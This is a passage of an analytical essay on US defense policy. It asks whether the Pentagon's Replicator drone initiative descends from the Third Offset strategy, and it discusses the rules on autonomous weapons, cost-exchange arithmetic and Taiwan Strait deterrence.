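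Grant was speaking in November 2025, however, after years of drone warfare in Ukraine, and he did not mention Replicator. In the same interview he told Manea that America's advantage over China was "never going to be numbers" and had to come from better technology. In his speeches and budget requests during the Third Offset, Work emphasized networks and learning machines much more than price. Cheap mass was probably part of his thinking, but not a large part of his program.

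Ylli Bajraktari, another former aide to Work, went further, telling Manea (2025, *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari*) that Replicator was "the realisation of this vision," along with Hellscape, a plan to saturate the Taiwan Strait with autonomous systems. He argues that the Third Offset always treated autonomy as a way to offset an opponent's mass, and that the United States cannot match China ship for ship. Yet his list of the Third Offset's main pillars matches four of Work's five building blocks, and none of these has to be cheap or numerous.

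Bajraktari also has a stake in the answer. He runs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that has called for a new offset strategy, and Work sits on its board, according to Memos to the President's *A Conversation with Bob Work*. SCSP published its proposal, *Offset-X* (2023), in May of that year, three months before Replicator. It called for a force that operates as a distributed network, combines people and machines into teams, and keeps an advantage in software. A later version, SCSP's *Offset-X Evolved* (2025), lists these three recommendations with a fourth, resilience, and describes all four as vindicated.

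Large numbers of cheap weapons are not among the four, so Offset-X stayed closer to Work's program than Replicator did. Hicks knew the organization, which had helped invite her to speak in May 2023, but she and Sherman do not mention Offset-X among Replicator's origins. Bajraktari now argues that a new offset needs no new technologies and should concentrate on "operationalising and scaling" those of the Third Offset, which would make Replicator the production stage of Work's idea.

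Work supported Replicator with reservations. In June 2024, about a month after the Pentagon announced the first deliveries, he voiced both praise and concern, especially about its funding and its possible effect on operations in the Taiwan Strait, as DiNardo (2024) reported in *Former deputy defense secretary talks Replicator concerns*. The same day, he joined a panel on drones in a war over Taiwan, the subject of CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024). His support does not make Replicator the successor to the Third Offset.

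### One more label

Hicks and Hunter's article also contains the best argument against a special link between Replicator and the Third Offset. They saw the Third Offset as "the latest in a long line of frameworks" that both parties had used to try to solve military problems through innovation. Hicks made much the same point in May 2023, when she named offset strategies, transformation and the revolution in military affairs among the "monikers" for the Pentagon's efforts over the decades, and said that all of them tried to turn change into military value. She added that innovation was a tool and "not a strategy itself."

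If the Pentagon starts such an effort every few years, any two of them will have a lot in common even if neither influenced the other. *Identifying the Continuity Patterns in the Contemporary U.S. Defence Planning* (Colom-Piella, Peña-Ramos and Zhykharava-Salodkaya, 2018) shows that the Third Offset itself repeated many earlier ideas. In the 1990s, believers in a revolution in military affairs, who thought information technology would transform war, already wanted small, networked forces organized in swarms. They also promised to do "more with less" as budgets shrank, much as Work promised more from a force that was not growing.

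Colom-Piella and colleagues attribute this continuity to an American strategic culture of seeking technical solutions to any military problem. They expected the Third Offset to guide planning until 2030, but the Pentagon had dropped the name by the year they published.

A recurring habit would explain the general similarities between the Third Offset and Replicator, including the faith in technology, the swarms and the deputy secretary's panel. It would not explain DIU's role or the careers of Sherman, McCord and Beck, which tie Replicator specifically to the Third Offset years. The founders' silence about the Third Offset is weak evidence against a connection, because Hicks and Hunter had written in 2017 that new administrations tend to avoid their predecessors' terms.

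Replicator's emphasis on large numbers and low price is the part least clearly inherited from the Third Offset. As late as May 2023, Hicks listed an "oversimplified focus on numbers of platforms" among the barriers to innovation, although she was objecting to numbers without capability. When she called for mass that August, she drew her examples from Ukraine, where cheap drones had shown their value in a war that began long after Work's speeches.

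## Where Replicator differed, and whether it was an offset

Analysts have rarely compared Replicator and the Third Offset point by point, so a comparison has to rest mainly on the two efforts' speeches, charters and budgets. The clearest difference is that Work wanted a better battle network, so that a force of the same size could decide and strike faster than its opponent, while Hicks wanted larger numbers. Replicator also paid for networking software, and Work also wanted cheap weapons, according to his former aide Greg Grant, but these were secondary aims.

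*Beyond the Third Offset* (2018), by James Hasik, then an associate professor at the National Defense University, describes an early argument inside the Pentagon over what the strategy should favor. One side wanted more long-range precision weapons, which the military already understood well, and the other wanted to try something new with AI. In Hasik's account, neither side asked for thousands of cheap drones.

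The two efforts also worked to different timetables. Stephen Welby's researchers looked a decade or more ahead, while Hicks gave Replicator two years at most. In *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023), William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute estimates that the Pentagon typically needs five years to produce something slightly new once it has the money, and 10 to 20 years if the technology is still in development. Replicator therefore had to buy things that already existed or nearly did. The Third Offset years had quick projects too, such as the conversion of the SM-6 missile, but Work left most decisions about what to buy to the next administration.

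The Third Offset was also a much broader collection of projects, from submarines to cyber weapons, and its request for fiscal 2017 was about seven times Replicator's planned $500 million a year. Human-machine teaming, the Third Offset's central idea, was to get about $600 million a year, so Replicator's planned budget for one class of equipment was nearly as large, before adjusting for inflation. Greenwalt thought Replicator's most radical aim was to change how the Pentagon buys technology in general.

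### People and machines

Work promised that machines would help people, and that only people would decide to use lethal force. This depends on a working link between people and machines, and Replicator's systems had to keep operating when an enemy broke that link. An uncrewed aircraft that loses contact can fly home, continue to a set location, attack a target that a person chose earlier, or choose a target itself. Only the last case gives the machine the decision that Work reserved for people. Replicator paid for jam-resistant communications, which should make that case less common. Because the Pentagon has kept most of the models secret, outsiders cannot tell what Replicator's systems do when they lose contact.

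Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, questioned the pairing of crewed and uncrewed forces, one of Work's five components. In written testimony to Congress, Clark (2023) argued that the pairing had made sense when the United States was dominant and wanted to be more efficient. Against China, he argued, it would make drones as predictable as the crewed ships and aircraft they accompanied, and Chinese doctrine concentrates on finding the weak points of such a force. He preferred the example of a warehouse where simple robots bring shelves to a worker, who picks out the items. People and machines still work together there, but the company has redesigned the job around what each does well. Clark also wrote that more involvement by operators would probably reduce performance in most missions, which is nearly the opposite of what Work had used the chess story to argue.

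### The rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems," which Ash Carter signed in November 2012, two years before the Third Offset began. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements." The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, seven months before Hicks announced Replicator.

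The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how advanced the technology is. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. It is human-supervised if an operator can watch it and stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. These categories are narrower than the "autonomous systems" in Replicator's goal, which included unarmed drones that the directive does not cover.

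The directive does not ban any of these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service stresses that this does not mean manual control. A person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. In a 2018 paper, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term.

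The weapons also have to pass realistic tests against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request instructions from the operator, so a weapon that has lost contact would have to break off. Changes to how a weapon operates, including changes from machine learning, require new tests. This requirement would have complicated Work's learning network, whose missiles were to get new software in the middle of a battle.

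Many of these weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs takes part both times, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need." Admiral Grady and Hicks held those two posts during Replicator's first 16 months, while also running the initiative. The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review. Congress first required notice of waivers in the defense policy law for fiscal 2026, which it passed after Hicks had left.

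Within months, people were disputing whether Replicator would hasten lethal autonomy. The Associated Press raised the possibility in Bajak's *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023). A short deadline and an enemy who jams communications are reasons to let a weapon act alone. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. But Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, said it was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense. According to an article in Lawfare, some leaders inside the department had misread the 2012 version as a barrier to autonomous systems, and the revision was meant mainly to clarify it.

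Clark expected the rules to slow Replicator down. He told Congress that letting commanders decide on each lethal use would require complicated controls, and software work that continued after the systems reached troops. The little public evidence doesn't strongly support either fear. The only weapon known to have arrived in quantity is the Switchblade, which would be semi-autonomous because its operator normally chooses the target on a video feed.

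The directive is now changing for reasons largely unrelated to Replicator. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never been on a fixed schedule. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what safeguards would apply if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. A defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop." That is hard to reconcile with the Congressional Research Service's reading that the directive also allows weapons with no human in the loop.

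The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the human-judgment rule into law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), its bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system. A weapon built to fight without communications would have difficulty meeting that requirement. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, Liang considered the Senate's rules far from certain to pass.

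### Mass against mass

Hasik defines an offset strategy as one designed to balance an opponent's known advantages with "asymmetric alternatives." By this definition, Replicator looks like the opposite of an offset, because China's advantage was mass and Hicks answered it with "mass of our own."

Clark came close to this objection on October 19, 2023, at a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on Replicator. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), he said that if the United States wanted to match "mass for mass" it had probably picked the wrong adversary. He argued that China would be fighting close to home, had no commitments around the world to distract it from American forces, and could field targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them. Clark wanted Replicator to pursue adaptability instead, by combining drones, sensors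 and weapons in ways that Chinese planners could not predict. He thought Ukraine's drones had succeeded because of how its forces used them, not simply because there were so many. His alternative emphasizes software and command, which makes it closer to Work's battle network than to Hicks's launch speech.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, thought the United States did need greater numbers of ships and aircraft. *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, his 2023 written testimony, described a "death spiral" in which each generation costs more and the military buys fewer. Cheap uncrewed systems could add to those numbers alongside carriers and stealth bombers. He cited an estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month and still replacing them. Replicator's whole target was probably smaller than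 one month of those losses, though many of Ukraine's drones were small commercial models with too little range for the Pacific.

Greenwalt liked the idea but thought the Pentagon's culture and purchasing rules made failure likely. He pointed out that an air defense system built to handle dozens of missiles may not cope with thousands of targets at once. He and the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, also worried that Replicator would take money from long-range missiles, which were already in short supply. Scharre agreed that the money should not come from missiles. Clark was willing to give up a few missiles because he saw drones as insurance against an invasion of Taiwan.

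Scharre and Greenwalt's testimony suggests a reply to the objection, though neither discussed whether Replicator was an offset. China gets its numbers from large crews, shipyards and missile factories. If the United States gets numbers by replacing crews with software and expensive ships with cheap machines, it reaches a similar result through a different advantage. Horowitz made the broader case for precise mass in Foreign Affairs in 2024. He argued that armed forces had for decades had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones, but that commercial manufacturing, cheap guidance and AI now let them field many accurate ones. He was a former adviser on Replicator, so he was partly defending his own work.

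Analysts were already arguing for larger numbers of weapons when the Third Offset began. In July 2014, T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, argued in War on the Rocks that many small, smart weapons would overtake the few exquisite ones the Pentagon preferred. Scharre's report *The Coming Swarm* came out that October, a month before Hagel's speech. At the 2023 hearing, he said the Pentagon should have started something like Replicator a decade earlier. Asked why it was happening now, he and Clark pointed to the threat from China and to the war in Ukraine, which had shown that cheap commercial drones worked in combat.

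### What a billion dollars buys

Whether cheap machines can stand in for people and money depends on the cost exchange. The Pentagon has not published an average price for Replicator's systems, but it planned to buy "multiple thousands" for about $1 billion. If that means at least 2,000, it implies an average of no more than roughly $500,000 each, unless the services added their own money. At an average of $200,000, $1 billion would buy 5,000.

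The table shows what a defender would spend in total to shoot down every system, at three illustrative costs per kill. These costs are round numbers, not Chinese prices.

| Defender's cost per system destroyed | 2,000 systems at $500,000 | 5,000 systems at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (two costly interceptors) | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| $1 million (one costly interceptor) | $2 billion | $5 billion |
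| $50,000 (guns or small interceptor drones) | $100 million | $250 million |

The attacker gains whenever the defender spends more to destroy a system than the attacker spent to buy it. Both fleets meet that condition against a $1 million interceptor, which costs five times as much as a system in the cheaper fleet. Against a $50,000 defense, systems in both fleets cost far more than the defender spends to destroy them.

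These sums assume that the whole billion goes to hardware, with nothing for software, training or transport, and that every system gets close enough that the defender must shoot at it. If half of them broke down or got lost on the way, the $500,000 fleet would only break even against $1 million interceptors. The cheaper fleet would still be ahead, but systems at that price may not have the range or reliability needed in the Pacific. The sums also leave out damage done by systems that get through, which would favor the attacker.

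Scharre gave one real example, the Russian Orlan-10 surveillance drone, which costs about $100,000. Ukrainian forces often left it alone because shooting it down would use up scarce medium-range missiles. So a cheap drone can succeed without the defender ever firing at it, and the number of interceptors a defender has may matter more than their price. Hasik had made a similar point about American missile defenses, which carry a limited number of rounds that often cost more than the missiles they stop.

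This arithmetic treats American drones as the targets. Clark made the opposite comparison, with Chinese ships, launchers and decoys as the targets and American weapons as the shots. A drone that costs China a lot to shoot down is still a poor buy if it is aimed at something cheaper than itself. Replicator needed a cost advantage in both comparisons, and the public record has no prices or test results to show that it had one.

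China can also make cheap drones. Hasik asked of the Third Offset "who is offsetting whom," since a new technology may help an opponent more than the country that introduced it. He was writing about AI, but the question is harder to answer for small drones. According to an industry statement submitted to the 2023 hearing, China had more than 90 percent of the consumer drone market, and Scharre said that even drones made in the United States relied on Chinese supply chains. He also recalled that China held a swarm demonstration soon after the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of about a hundred drones.

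Replicator's means fit the definition of an offset, because it tried to use technology instead of people and large budgets to build up numbers. It is much less clear that the technology was an American advantage. The second offset relied on stealth and precision weapons that the Soviet Union struggled to match, whereas China was already the world's leading maker of small drones when Replicator began.

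### A theory of victory

Hasik's main complaint about the Third Offset was that it lacked what a good strategy needs, "an economical theory of victory," meaning an explanation of how the chosen means would win at an acceptable cost. He thought Work's Pentagon had concentrated on AI and autonomy and done little about the organization and doctrine needed to use them. He suggested a distant blockade of China's sea trade, drawing on an earlier proposal by Hammes. The blockade would wear down China's economy until both sides accepted a stalemate, and it needed no new technology. Hasik said that this could be called an offset too, "just not a technological one."

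Replicator is open to the same complaint. Hicks named an opponent, a quantity and a deadline, but did not explain how thousands of drones would decide a war. Clark told the subcommittee that the analysis used to choose the first systems was weak.

Replicator's defenders have their best answer in Hellscape, Admiral Paparo's plan for the Taiwan Strait. Clark said at the hearing that Replicator and Hellscape together might defeat an invasion or at least slow it, and so weaken Chinese leaders' confidence that they could succeed. This approach is economical because the United States would only have to make one crossing too slow and inflict too many losses, without matching China's whole fleet. This is the deterrence by denial that Work wanted. A blockade would take much longer to work, and China might hold Taiwan by then.

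For Hellscape to work, enough systems would have to be near the strait before a war started, and they would have to operate together. Clark doubted that the services would integrate them well, and warned that China would adapt unless the United States kept changing what it fielded and how. The few hundred Switchblades that had reached troops by mid-2025 are a small start. Because they are short-range weapons, troops would have to launch them from Taiwan or close to the invasion fleet.
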